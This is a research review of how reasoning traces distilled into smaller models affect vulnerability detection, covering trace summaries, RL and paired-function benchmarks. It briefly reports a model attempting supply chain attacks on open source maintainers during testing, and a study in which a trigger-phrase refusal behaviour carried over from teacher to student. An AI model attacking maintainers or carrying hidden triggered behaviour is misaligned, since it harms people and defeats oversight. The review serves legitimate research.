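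The digit experiment also provides little evidence about knowledge, because random digits ruin the arithmetic but leave in place the names of theorems and methods and the reasons for using them. The equivalent in security would be to falsify the buffer sizes in a trace but keep the statement that `memcpy` does not check lengths. Random errors are also relatively harmless, because they are inconsistent and so don't push the student towards any particular mistake. Consistent errors by the teacher about a type of flaw might do more damage. The tolerance for wrong answers in mathematics is therefore weak evidence against filtering them out of security data, as VulnLLM-R's developers did.

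The same researchers ran the many-attempts test, using an automatic check to pick out any correct answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard contest problems, one attempt by a distilled student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training. Students that gained little from extra attempts also gained little from traces. For example, Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 10% with eight attempts and improved only marginally after fine-tuning. This is probably the best evidence for elicitation, since it suggests that traces make a student reliably do what it could previously do only occasionally, and that a student without existing ability to bring out gains little from them.

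### Which part of a trace matters

Deleting steps from the middle of a trace does much more damage than cutting off its end. In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 students of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters with larger Qwen3 models as teachers. In one experiment, students trained to predict only the trace did about as well as those trained to predict the question, trace and answer, while those not trained to predict the trace did much worse.

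They then trained the 4B and 8B students on only the first half of each example, which preserved about 91% of the accuracy that full examples gave on two years of AIME problems. Training on only the second half was much less useful. They also had GPT-5.1 find where the trace first reached the correct answer in 100 examples from each dataset, and this point was typically near the middle. The text before it contained the interpretation of the question, the first ideas and several corrections, while the rest was mostly rechecking and restatement.

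The 91% is a share of the final score, not of the improvement, so it overstates how much of the benefit survived. The students also learned partly from the teacher's full probabilities, which customers of a closed model don't normally get. Even so, the result fits well with the results from corrupted traces, because cutting a trace in half leaves the remaining part coherent, while shuffling it breaks the coherence throughout.

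### When the student is too small

Nearly all of the successes so far involve students of 7 billion parameters or more. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on answers to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the training data used long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, and the other used short worked solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. These are the average scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

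| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |

All five student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short solutions, while the larger ones did better with long traces. The teacher's strength had a similar but less consistent effect. The three smallest students learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, but the 3B students did slightly better with the large teacher. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9 when trained on a mix of one part long traces to four parts short solutions, which was better than with either kind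 alone.

Training on long traces reduced the performance of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics much less than that of the general model of the same size. Li, Yue and colleagues conjecture from this that small student models struggle with long traces because they lack knowledge of the subject. This is plausible, but the specialised model had also been trained on far more mathematical working, so familiarity with the form may explain the result instead.

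These results compare long traces with short ones, so they don't show that long traces are useless to small students. DeepSeek's 1.5B student did well on contest mathematics after training on more than a hundred times as many samples. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) likewise found that a 0.8-billion-parameter student did best with full traces. It compared about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers with versions that another model had shortened to 9–21% of their original length. With full fine-tuning on a large Qwen teacher's traces, the student scored 53% on full traces and 48% to 50% on shortened ones.

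Part of that student's difficulty was ending its answers. After training on one of the shortened sets, it hit the length limit on 23% of questions, although its typical answer was short. A student trained only on final answers almost never stopped and scored 0.1%, so its score doesn't measure its knowledge. However, the 0.6B and 1.7B students in Chen and colleagues' experiments barely improved. Small students can learn from traces, but they seem to need more of them and to improve less.

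### Can facts come through as well?

Students are missing few of the facts they need for mathematics, so the mathematics results don't rule out that fine-tuning can transfer facts. When Griot and colleagues shortened the traces, their three larger students, with full fine-tuning and the Qwen teacher, lost 4.7 to 8.5 points in medicine but only 1.4 to 4.0 in science. They argue that medical traces are dense with drug names, dosages and reasons to avoid a treatment, so each word removed does more harm.

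This suggests that content matters in a subject full of facts, and it makes medicine a better guide to security than contest mathematics. Nearly two thirds of the Qwen teacher's traces were medical, so the students would have had plenty of chances to learn the facts. However, full traces might also have helped by teaching the students to write down relevant facts they already knew before choosing an answer. Testing them on facts that never appeared in the traces would help settle this.

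Scores can even rise when the training text contains no facts or reasoning. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teacher models on benchmark questions, had them write lists of numbers, and trained smaller or equal-sized students from the same model family on 3,000 of these lists. On GPQA Diamond, four students improved by 3.2 points on average. Much of this improvement may not come from the teachers' benchmark training. For one student, the researchers also tried lists from a teacher that had never trained on the benchmark, and training on those lists produced more than half of the improvement. The remaining difference was 1.5 points, or three questions out of 198.

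The same control gave a clearer result on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The student scored 56.3% after training on the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers and 47.4% after training on the other teacher's. The benchmark-trained teacher had learned from different questions than those in the test, so the student probably got better at that kind of question without learning particular facts. Most results come from a single training run, and two of the four students hardly changed on this test. Earlier research on number lists also found that traits passed between models only when they shared a base model. A developer who trains an open model on a proprietary teacher's text therefore can't count on this effect.

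The study also suggests that text doesn't pass on a behaviour it never displays, which matters more for ordinary distillation. The researchers trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger phrase. Students that learned only from these teachers' text refused about 2% of such requests, no more than untrained models did. Students that learned from the teacher's full probabilities refused up to 85.5%. A useful skill, such as recognising a rare type of flaw, probably won't transfer through text either if none of the collected traces call for it.

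### Steps that recur and that the student lacks

*Artifact Distillation* (Ozdayi and Wadhwa, 2026) used no training. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a set of problems and wrote notes on its methods, each with a line describing when to use it. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 chose notes based on these lines, then answered new problems with the chosen notes in its prompt. Haiku's weights never changed, so any improvement came from the information in the notes or the behaviour they prompted.

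| Task | Haiku's score without notes | With notes | Opus's lead before notes | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting pieces of cut shapes | 58.7 | 70.7 | 23.3 | 52% |
| Matching columns between tables | 49.8 | 67.5 | 29.9 | 59% |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 67.6 | 66.6 | 24.0 | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 55.9 | 55.2 | 38.6 | 0% |

The size of the teacher's lead did not predict how much the notes helped. From the notes that Haiku chose most often, Ozdayi and Wadhwa concluded that helpful advice must apply to many of the new problems and supply a step the student would otherwise skip.

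Both conditions held for the cut shapes, where Haiku traced the boundary of each region in 23% of its answers without notes and 46% with them. On the word puzzles, the note Haiku chose most often was to look for a hidden word that the listed words had in common, but Haiku already did this in 87% of its answers. In mathematics, the notes described techniques that were new to Haiku, but each was so narrow that Haiku chose none in 75% of runs.

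The explanation came after the results and rests on four tasks with 119 test problems in total, so it needs testing elsewhere. It is useful because it separates two ways distillation can fail. A student may gain nothing because the teacher's method is already familiar, in which case more traces of the same kind won't help. It may also gain nothing because every new case needs something different, and then more traces might help if there are enough to cover the cases that come up.

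### A prediction for security

If traces mainly organise and bring out existing knowledge, they should help less with finding vulnerabilities than with contest mathematics. Judging whether a C function is vulnerable often depends on particular facts, such as what a library function returns when it fails, which code has to free a block of memory, or what happens when an integer overflows. A student model that hasn't learned that `realloc` leaves the old block allocated when it fails can plan and backtrack at length and still miss the leak.

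Within security, the gains should also be largest where the student knows the rule but applies it carelessly, and where the same procedure works on many functions, such as following a length from where it enters the program to every write that uses it. They should be smallest where the flaw depends on an unusual API or one project's conventions. Such a convention might be new to the student, but it would rarely recur.

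Qwen3-8B's small gain from GPT-5.4's explanations is consistent with this, but the gain may have been small because the explanations never showed a search for the flaw, not because the student lacked facts. A fairer test would quiz the student on the relevant rules before training, then compare its gains on flaws whose rules it got right with its gains on the rest. Researchers could also repeat the corruption experiment with false statements about APIs instead of random digits.

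The prediction might fail for two main reasons. Models trained on large amounts of code may already know most of the rules, so elicitation alone could improve their performance substantially. A security dataset can also include the rules explicitly and repeat them across thousands of examples, as the medical traces may have done with facts about drugs, so that the student learns the facts along with the method. It would be strong evidence against the prediction if students gained just as much on flaws whose rules they had not known and the traces did not contain.

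## Whether the student needs answers, summaries or full reasoning traces

Customers of proprietary reasoning models normally see only answers and summaries, so they can't train a student on full traces like those that worked so well for DeepSeek's students. Some developers evidently want the hidden traces, since OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted a campaign to extract them.

Summaries leave out much of a model's reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini condenses about 3,200 tokens of reasoning into a summary of about 690. In one example, a problem about the directions of two vectors, the summary lists the steps without the algebra, which appears only in the final answer.

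### OpenAI's comparison of traces with summaries

The most direct evidence on security tasks comes from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, the teacher that worked on the programming and defensive security tasks was an "Astra-class" model, meaning one comparable to OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries users can see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a light round of RL that rewarded correct answers.

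OpenAI tested the students on two cybersecurity benchmarks, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. It checks each stage by running code. These are the students' scores, in per cent, with the budget being the number of tokens they could use, by a weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Budget | Summaries | Full traces | Difference |
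|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | about 520,000 | 13.9 | 20.3 | +6.4 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | about 520,000 | 26.2 | 36.0 | +9.8 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | about 16,000 | 18.0 | 13.6 | −4.4 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | about 520,000 | 1.5 | 13.3 | +11.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | about 520,000 | 30.6 | 38.4 | +7.8 |

The student trained on full traces led on both tests at the largest budget, before and after RL, but fell behind on ExploitBench at a small budget. webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) also reports that the advantage persisted after RL at higher budgets.

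Part of the full-trace student's advantage may be a habit of working for longer, which is not specific to security. Raising the token budget from about 16,000 to about 520,000 improved its ExploitBench score by 22 points and the summary student's by 8. Students tend to copy the length of the text they train on. When Griot and colleagues shortened their teachers' traces, the students' own reasoning became 3 to 19 times shorter. Students trained on the full traces hit the 8,192-token limit on up to 15% of questions. A student that reasons at length will run out of tokens on a small budget and make better use of a large one.

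Neither student came close to the teacher. Gooding (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. If the teacher in the experiment was equally strong and the student started from zero, full traces plus RL closed 36% of the gap, and summaries plus RL 26%. A higher starting score would make both shares smaller.

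Press accounts of the experiment omit the starting score, the student's name and size, the number of training examples, and how much the scores vary between runs. They also mention no students trained on answers alone, on traces from an open model, or with RL but no distillation. The full-trace student presumably saw far more text than the summary student, and the accounts describe no control for that.

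OpenAI has an interest in the conclusion that exact traces need protecting, because it already hides them and the same document supports legislation that would let the US government sanction foreign groups for extracting capabilities. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding traces because users pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous agent is going astray. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and OpenAI did publish the low-budget result that went against its argument. It says it is still testing other students and training procedures.

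### Answers alone

Griot and colleagues did include students trained only on answers. With LoRA fine-tuning and a large Qwen teacher, their average scores across mathematics, science, medicine and common sense were as follows, in per cent:

| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces (two versions) | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 52.8 | 50.6 and 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | 62.0 and 62.1 | 59.0 |
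| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.2 | 83.0 and 81.5 | 78.1 |

Full traces beat shortened ones in all 14 combinations of teacher, student and training method. The better version of the shortened traces for each student still recovered between 46% and 84% of the performance lost by training on answers alone. The shortened traces were probably better teaching material than a commercial summary, because the model that shortened them had instructions to keep the essential steps. The study didn't test whether the differences would last after RL.

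### Approximate traces in mathematics and science

Zhang and colleagues tested reconstructed traces, which are full-length reasoning that approximates a hidden trace. In the March 2026 version of their study, the teacher was GPT-5 mini and the student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The student scored 56.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, when trained on answers and summaries, and 77.6% when trained on reconstructed traces. On JEEBench, which takes physics, chemistry and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the scores were 11.7% and 42.3%, respectively.

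These differences make the traces look more powerful than they were, because training on answers and summaries had made the student worse. A revised version of the study, with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, includes the same student's scores before any fine-tuning:

| Training text for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 28.9 |
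| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 0.8 |
| Answers and summaries | 19.8 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Reconstructed traces (better version) | 76.0 | 43.7 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

If both versions tested the student in the same way, the March score of 77.6% on MATH500 was only about 6 points above the untrained model's. The other 14 points of the reported difference arose because training on answers and summaries lowered the student's score. On JEEBench, training on traces raised the score by 14 points, while training on answers and summaries lowered it by 17.

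With GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher, the damage was much greater. Qwen probably kept most of its mathematical ability after 10,000 examples of correct work, but learned to write a vague plan and go straight to an answer. This would be another case of a copied style hiding an ability.

OpenAI's student trained on summaries may have had the same problem. Its score on SEC-bench Pro rose from 1.5% to 30.6% after only light RL, which looks more like recovering a suppressed ability than learning a new one. If so, part of the difference between the students before RL came from harm done by the summaries rather than skill gained from the traces. The starting model's score would show whether training on summaries lowered performance.

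The last row of the table also matters, because anyone can obtain traces from R1. Qwen did as well on JEEBench when trained on these as when trained on the reconstructed traces, and it did better in programming. Zhang and colleagues point out that R1 is about as strong as GPT-5.4 mini on these benchmarks, so the student had little to gain from the closed model. Training on a security model far stronger than every open one might help the student more.

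When Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher, they could compare real traces with reconstructed ones. Qwen scored 74.4% on MATH500 after fine-tuning on the better reconstructed traces, slightly above the 72.2% it scored with real traces. On JEEBench it scored 37.1% with reconstructed traces and 43.7% with real ones, so the reconstructed traces gave a little over half of the improvement that real traces did. The researchers suggest that reconstructed traces sometimes work better because R1's real ones include dead ends. In a search for vulnerabilities, though, the student can learn from a dead end how to rule out a suspicion, so removing it might not help.

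Programming is the subject in this study closest to security, and the gains there were weak. Reconstructed traces from GPT-5.4 mini did not change Qwen's score. A second student, Llama-3.1-8B, got worse at programming with every kind of training text, including R1's real traces. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the traces taught a style of reasoning suited to mathematics.

### Practice after distillation

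Zhang's and Griot's groups tested their students immediately after fine-tuning, but a developer with enough computing power would probably continue with RL. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the same mathematics questions with distillation, with RL, or with one followed by the other. RL beat distillation in almost every case, and distillation followed by RL beat both, though the paper tested the combination only on students of up to 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek found that distillation beat RL for its 32-billion-parameter model, possibly because R1 was a much stronger teacher than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that taught most of Javaheri and colleagues' students.

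RL improved single-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, but distillation did more to raise the share of problems that a student could solve at least once in many attempts. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats unlikely answers. Supervised fine-tuning heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to something the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its attempts over more approaches, including some that it uses badly. RL then concentrates the student's attempts on the approaches that succeed.

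This explains how a rough trace could be enough. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

When $p$, the student's chance of solving a task in one attempt, is zero, RL never has a success to reward. If distillation raises $p$ to 2%, there is a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. The training text therefore only has to get the student to succeed occasionally for RL to build on it.

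Javaheri and colleagues tested this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama student and an open Qwen teacher, whose real traces were available for comparison. After RL, approximate traces improved the student about as much as the full traces did, although approximate traces can look ineffective right after distillation.

They also trained half-billion-parameter students on text from a teacher whose output they had deliberately degraded, lowering its accuracy by 10%, 30% or 86%. After RL, the students trained on the first two versions almost matched one trained on clean text and did better than a student trained with RL alone. The student trained on the worst text never caught up, so there is a limit to how degraded the text can be.

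### Exact traces or just long ones?

OpenAI concluded that protecting traces limits the transfer of capabilities, and that students given full traces in bulk could gain skills useful beyond the original tasks. Javaheri and colleagues concluded that hiding traces does little if others can approximate them. The results conflict less than the conclusions, because OpenAI compared full traces with summaries, while Javaheri and colleagues compared them with approximate traces. Both results could hold if summaries leave out too much to teach a student well, but rough, full-length traces work as well as exact ones. The accounts of OpenAI's experiment describe no student trained on approximate traces, so the experiment is better evidence that students need long reasoning than that they need the teacher's exact words.

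Another result from Griot and colleagues suggests the same. They cut full traces to the length of the shorter set of rewritten traces, keeping the teacher's exact words for the opening of each. Students trained on these cut traces usually did no better than students trained on the rewritten ones, and some smaller students did clearly worse. But the cut traces also lacked their later steps, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of exact wording.

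None of these studies tested rough traces on security, which leaves a large gap in the case for them. Javaheri and colleagues used only mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues used mathematics, exam science and general programming. A worked solution in mathematics already shows most of the route to the answer, so an approximate trace may be close to the real one. A vulnerability report describes the flaw the teacher found but probably contains little about the places it searched without success, so that part of the search may be much harder to approximate.

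Security tasks can also need many correct steps in a row. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and RL rewards only the finished exploit. A student that gets each step right 60% of the time will succeed in about 8% of attempts, which is plenty for RL to learn from. At 30% per step, it will succeed in about 0.24% of attempts, and there is an 86% chance that 64 attempts will all fail. A moderate loss of quality in the training text could therefore determine whether RL works. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding partial progress.

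By contrast, light RL at the largest budget raised the scores of OpenAI's summary student by 12 points on ExploitBench and 29 on SEC-bench Pro. These gains were larger than the full-trace student's leads after RL, which were 10 and 8 points, so light RL seems to have mattered more on these two tests than the choice between summaries and traces. It isn't clear whether more RL would have removed the full-trace student's lead, since light RL widened it on one test and narrowed it on the other.

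The evidence so far favours long, full reasoning over summaries, but gives little reason to think that the reasoning must be an exact copy of a frontier model's. A stronger test would fine-tune three copies of one model, one on Astra's traces, one on approximate traces and one on R1's traces, then give all three the same long run of RL and compare them on security tasks. If the copy trained on Astra's traces still did best, that would be good evidence that exact frontier traces teach a skill that a model can't easily learn through RL instead.

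## Whether the student learns the flaw or the look of vulnerable code

The short C function below, invented for illustration, stores a user's name in a 64-byte field:

```c
int set_name(struct user *u, const char *src, size_t len)
{
    memcpy(u->name, src, len);    /* u->name holds 64 bytes */
    u->name_len = len;
    return 0;
}
```

If `len` is 65 or more, `memcpy` writes past the end of the field. The patched version is the same except that it starts with a check:

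```c
    if (len > sizeof(u->name))
        return -1;
```

The patched version still has the raw copy and the length chosen by the caller, so a model that relies on these features will get exactly one version right. Getting both right without luck should require working out whether anything stops `len` from exceeding 64 before the copy. However, a model that clears any function containing a length comparison would also pass, even though it would wrongly clear a version whose check allowed 4,096 bytes.

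The paired test comes from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, which treats each of PrimeVul's 5,480 pairs as a single question with four possible outcomes: the model gets both halves right, labels both vulnerable, labels both safe, or reverses them. StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter code model, had an F1 of 68% on an older dataset called BigVul, but 18% on PrimeVul after training on it. It got 2% of the PrimeVul pairs right and labelled both halves safe in 88%.

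The share of pairs that a model gets right can mislead, since a coin toss gets 25% right. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, therefore subtract the share of reversed pairs. For complete pairs, the result equals discrimination, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Recall includes the correct pairs and those where the model flags both halves, while the false positive rate includes the reversed pairs and the same both-flagged pairs, so the both-flagged pairs cancel. A coin toss scores zero because it reverses as many pairs as it gets right.

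### The same flaws beside two kinds of safe code

Huang and colleagues used vulnerable-patched pairs to study what fine-tuning teaches. They merged PrimeVul with DiverseVul and CVEfixes, two other collections of real C and C++ code, and built two datasets around the same 24,747 vulnerable functions. The safe examples are 19,418 patched versions of those functions in one dataset and 19,418 unrelated functions with no known flaw in the other. Since the vulnerable code is the same, a large difference in results between the two datasets should come from the safe code.

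The five students were Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The researchers trained each one on each dataset in two ways, once on the labels alone and once on GPT-5.4's explanations followed by the labels, which produced 20 fine-tuned models. They trained each model with a small LoRA adapter (rank 8) for three passes over the training data. They put all the code from each commit in either the training data or the test data, so no student saw half of a test pair during training.

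They were looking for what they call the "semantic trap", in which a student recognises code that resembles vulnerable code without understanding the flaw. They expected a trapped student to be good at telling vulnerable code from unrelated functions but bad at telling it from patched versions. Its accuracy would also depend on how much text the patch changed, and its performance would fall when someone rewrote the code without changing what it does.

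### What flagging everything would score

Qwen3-8B showed the first symptom clearly. After training on labels, with unrelated functions as the safe examples, it had an F1 of 83.65% on new data of the same kind. On pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions, it flagged nearly everything and had an F1 of 72.69%. That score is weaker than it sounds, because a program that always answers "vulnerable" would also get a fairly high F1 on these pairs.

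Let $\pi$ be the share of test functions that are vulnerable. A program that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

We can recover $\pi$ from the student's own scores. If $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B had a recall of 97.46%, a false positive rate of 94.38% and a precision of 57.96%, which together imply that about 57.2% of the test samples were vulnerable ($\pi \approx 0.572$). Flagging every sample would therefore score an F1 of about 72.8%, slightly more than Qwen3-8B did. The other four students trained in this way scored between 72.4% and 72.9%, so none of them did meaningfully better than flagging everything.

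The same reasoning applies to a program that flags functions at random. If it flags a share $p$ of all functions, its recall is $p$ and its precision is still $\pi$, which gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi p}{\pi + p}$$

This rises with $p$, so a model can improve its F1 just by flagging more code. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that, across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a correlation of 0.86 with how often a model flagged both halves of a pair, but only 0.16 with how often it got the pair right.

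Flagging more code also explains most of the 16 points of F1 that Qwen3-8B gained on patched pairs by learning from GPT-5.4's explanations. The model went from flagging about 27% of all functions to about 47%. A program that flagged functions at random at those two rates would have gained 15 points, going from an F1 of 36.4% to 51.4%. With roughly 4,400 functions in the test set, chance alone could produce the 3-point rise in discrimination.

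### What the explanations added

Looking at discrimination for all five students makes it easier to see what the explanations contributed. These figures, in percentage points, come from the recall and false positive rates that Huang and colleagues report:

| Student | Trained and tested on unrelated code: labels | Explanations | Trained on unrelated code, tested on patches: labels | Explanations | Trained and tested on patches: labels | Explanations |
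|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.6 | 34.5 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 62.5 | 36.1 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 11.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.3 | 37.1 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 49.7 | 24.4 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 58.5 | 31.0 | 2.6 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 3.1 |

Training on the explanations raised Qwen3-8B's discrimination on unrelated code from 7.2 points to 34.5. A student that had learned to find flaws should also notice when a patch removes one, but the fine-tuned model's discrimination on patches was only 3.7 points. It had probably learned which kinds of function tend to contain flaws. That could help a reviewer decide which parts of a large project to review first, but not determine whether a flaw is there.

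Huang and colleagues emphasise that explanations reduced false alarms on patched code. After training on unrelated code, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 94% of patched functions when it learned from labels and 65% when it learned from explanations. But its recall fell from 97% to 69%, so its discrimination rose by only about two points. Most of the drop in false alarms came from flagging less code overall, both vulnerable and patched.

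When the students trained on patched pairs, four of the five discriminated better after learning from labels alone than from explanations. The average was 9.5 points with labels and 5.5 with explanations. This is probably the study's strongest evidence against distillation, because the labels cost nothing extra and contain none of the teacher's reasoning. Recall was also much lower with explanations. DeepSeek-LLM-7B found 73% of the vulnerable functions after training on labels, but only 46% after training on explanations.

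The researchers think that having to write an argument makes students more cautious about flagging code, so they call it safe when they can't make a complete case for a flaw. This fits the results on the patched pairs, where four of the five students flagged less code, both vulnerable and patched, after learning from explanations. It fits the results on unrelated code less well. Caution alone would have lowered both recall and the false positive rate, but Qwen3-8B's recall fell from 84% to 61% while its false positive rate rose from 23% to 27%.

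Another possible explanation is that the training loss weights every token equally. A student that learns from labels is therefore trained almost entirely on the verdict, while one that learns from explanations is trained mostly to reproduce GPT-5.4's prose. At test time, the student trained on explanations also has to write its own argument before reaching a verdict, so an early mistake about a missing check can determine that verdict.

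Training on labels from patched pairs doesn't seem to have taught the students to find flaws either. After this training, Qwen3-8B scored 9.9 points on new pairs but only 2.2 on unrelated code, where two of the other students scored below zero. A model that can tell a vulnerable function from its own patched version should easily tell it from an unrelated safe function. The students may instead have learned what patched code tends to look like, for example that it has more checks.

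Cichoń and Dmitruk provide some evidence that such a shortcut is available. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to decide which half of a pair was vulnerable. Across 67 models, the probe ranked the vulnerable half above the patched one in 76% to 83% of pairs. The written verdicts of the six models they examined most closely did so in only 50% to 57%, counting ties as coin tosses. But the patched half was longer in 87.5% of pairs. The probe was still typically right in 78% of pairs when the halves were nearly equal in length, but in only about 55%, close to chance, when the patch had removed code. The models therefore contain a signal that their verdicts don't reflect, but it seems to track the kind of code that patches add rather than the flaw itself.

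### Harmless rewrites and small patches

To test whether the students depended on superficial features, Huang and colleagues rewrote every test function in seven ways that leave its behaviour unchanged. They renamed the parameters, renamed the function, inserted code that can never run, added random comments, added spaces, added line breaks, or appended an unused function. In the example at the start of this section, renaming `len` to `qx7` has no effect on whether the copy overflows.

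The students trained on labels lost 3.9 to 7.2 F1 points. Most of those trained on explanations lost no more than 1.1 points, and a few improved slightly. Huang and colleagues consider this a real benefit of distilled reasoning. A student that writes out what the code does may well be less affected by a stray comment.

The evidence for this benefit is weaker than it looks, because a student that guessed at random would lose no accuracy under any rewrite. The explanation-trained students were close to guessing on patched pairs, so they had little accuracy to lose. F1 can also stay the same while many individual verdicts change, as long as about as many become right as become wrong. The share of functions whose verdict changed after each rewrite would measure stability better.

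The researchers also checked whether students did better when the patch changed more of the code. They measured this with CodeBLEU, a similarity score that combines shared text with shared program structure and data flow, and retrained the students on a version of the data in which every function had its counterpart. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with discrimination calculated from the published rates:

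| Similarity of the two halves | Labels: F1 | Labels: discrimination | Explanations: F1 | Explanations: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 50.4 | 7.6 | 48.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 52.7 | 14.7 | 46.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.85–0.90 | 56.2 | 15.5 | 46.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.80–0.85 | 58.8 | 21.3 | 47.8 | 9.5 |
| 0.75–0.80 | 63.1 | 28.2 | 50.7 | 11.6 |

With labels, the student improved steadily as the patches got larger. The relationship was weak for individual functions (a rank correlation of −0.07 between similarity and performance) but statistically significant for all five students. With explanations, no student showed a significant relationship.

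Huang and colleagues warn that the students trained on explanations may have done too badly at every patch size for a trend to show, so their results don't establish that explanations freed them from depending on patch size. In the table, Qwen3-8B's discrimination tends to rise with larger patches even after training on explanations, although the last row covers only about 240 functions, so it is noisy. Larger patches may also be easier for legitimate reasons, since a human reviewer would notice thirty new lines of validation more easily than a `<` that became `<=`. The clearest result is that the student trained on labels did better at every level of similarity.

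### Eight kinds of faulty argument

Since the explanation-trained students write out their reasoning, it is possible to look at where it goes wrong. Qwen3.5-plus, which judged the faulty arguments for Huang and colleagues, summarised each mistake, grouped a sample of 3,000 summaries into eight categories and assigned every error to one of them. The examples here are invented:

| Kind of error | Example |
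|---|---|
| Control flow | Overlooking an early return that stops the program from reaching the copy |
| Library behaviour | Assuming that `free(NULL)` crashes, when it does nothing |
| Missing context | Ignoring a check that the calling function makes |
| Types and arithmetic | Treating an unsigned length as if it could be negative |
| Definition of the flaw | Noticing a real problem but putting it in the wrong category |
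| Concurrency and object lifetimes | Missing that another thread can free an object still in use |
| Trust in inputs | Treating data that the program has already validated as hostile |
| Invented code | Describing a variable or call that the function doesn't contain |

False alarms and missed flaws had different causes. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was trained on unrelated code and tested on patched pairs, mistakes about control flow caused 32% of its false alarms but only 6% of its misses, and mistakes about library behaviour caused 18% and 5%. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B in the same setting, wrong definitions caused 37% of misses and 22% of false alarms, while mistakes about concurrency and object lifetimes caused 25% of misses and 10% of false alarms. Wrong definitions were the most common error overall.

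Students' lack of facts about APIs is unlikely to be the whole problem, though it was the basis for the earlier prediction that distillation would help less in security. Mistakes about library behaviour, the clearest case of missing facts, caused many false alarms. But control-flow mistakes caused nearly twice as many for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and following the order in which code runs is a general skill that a trace could demonstrate.

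The categories may be unreliable, because one language model generated them and sorted the errors, using another model's explanations as ground truth. Huang and colleagues found similar distributions across students and training sets and concluded that the weaknesses are systemic. The similarity could also come from the way the judge model sorts errors. Having human experts independently sort a sample would help distinguish between these explanations.

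The analysis also leaves out correct verdicts that rest on bad arguments, which may be very common. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) examined 400 answers from the small model Qwen3-4B, 138 of which correctly called a function vulnerable. Only 16 of the 138 named the right CWE or a close relative, and 9 of those 16 blamed something unrelated to the real flaw. About 15 of the 138 identified the flaw, including the few that found the cause but gave the wrong CWE. Any measure based on verdicts, including discrimination, could therefore credit a student with finding flaws it missed.

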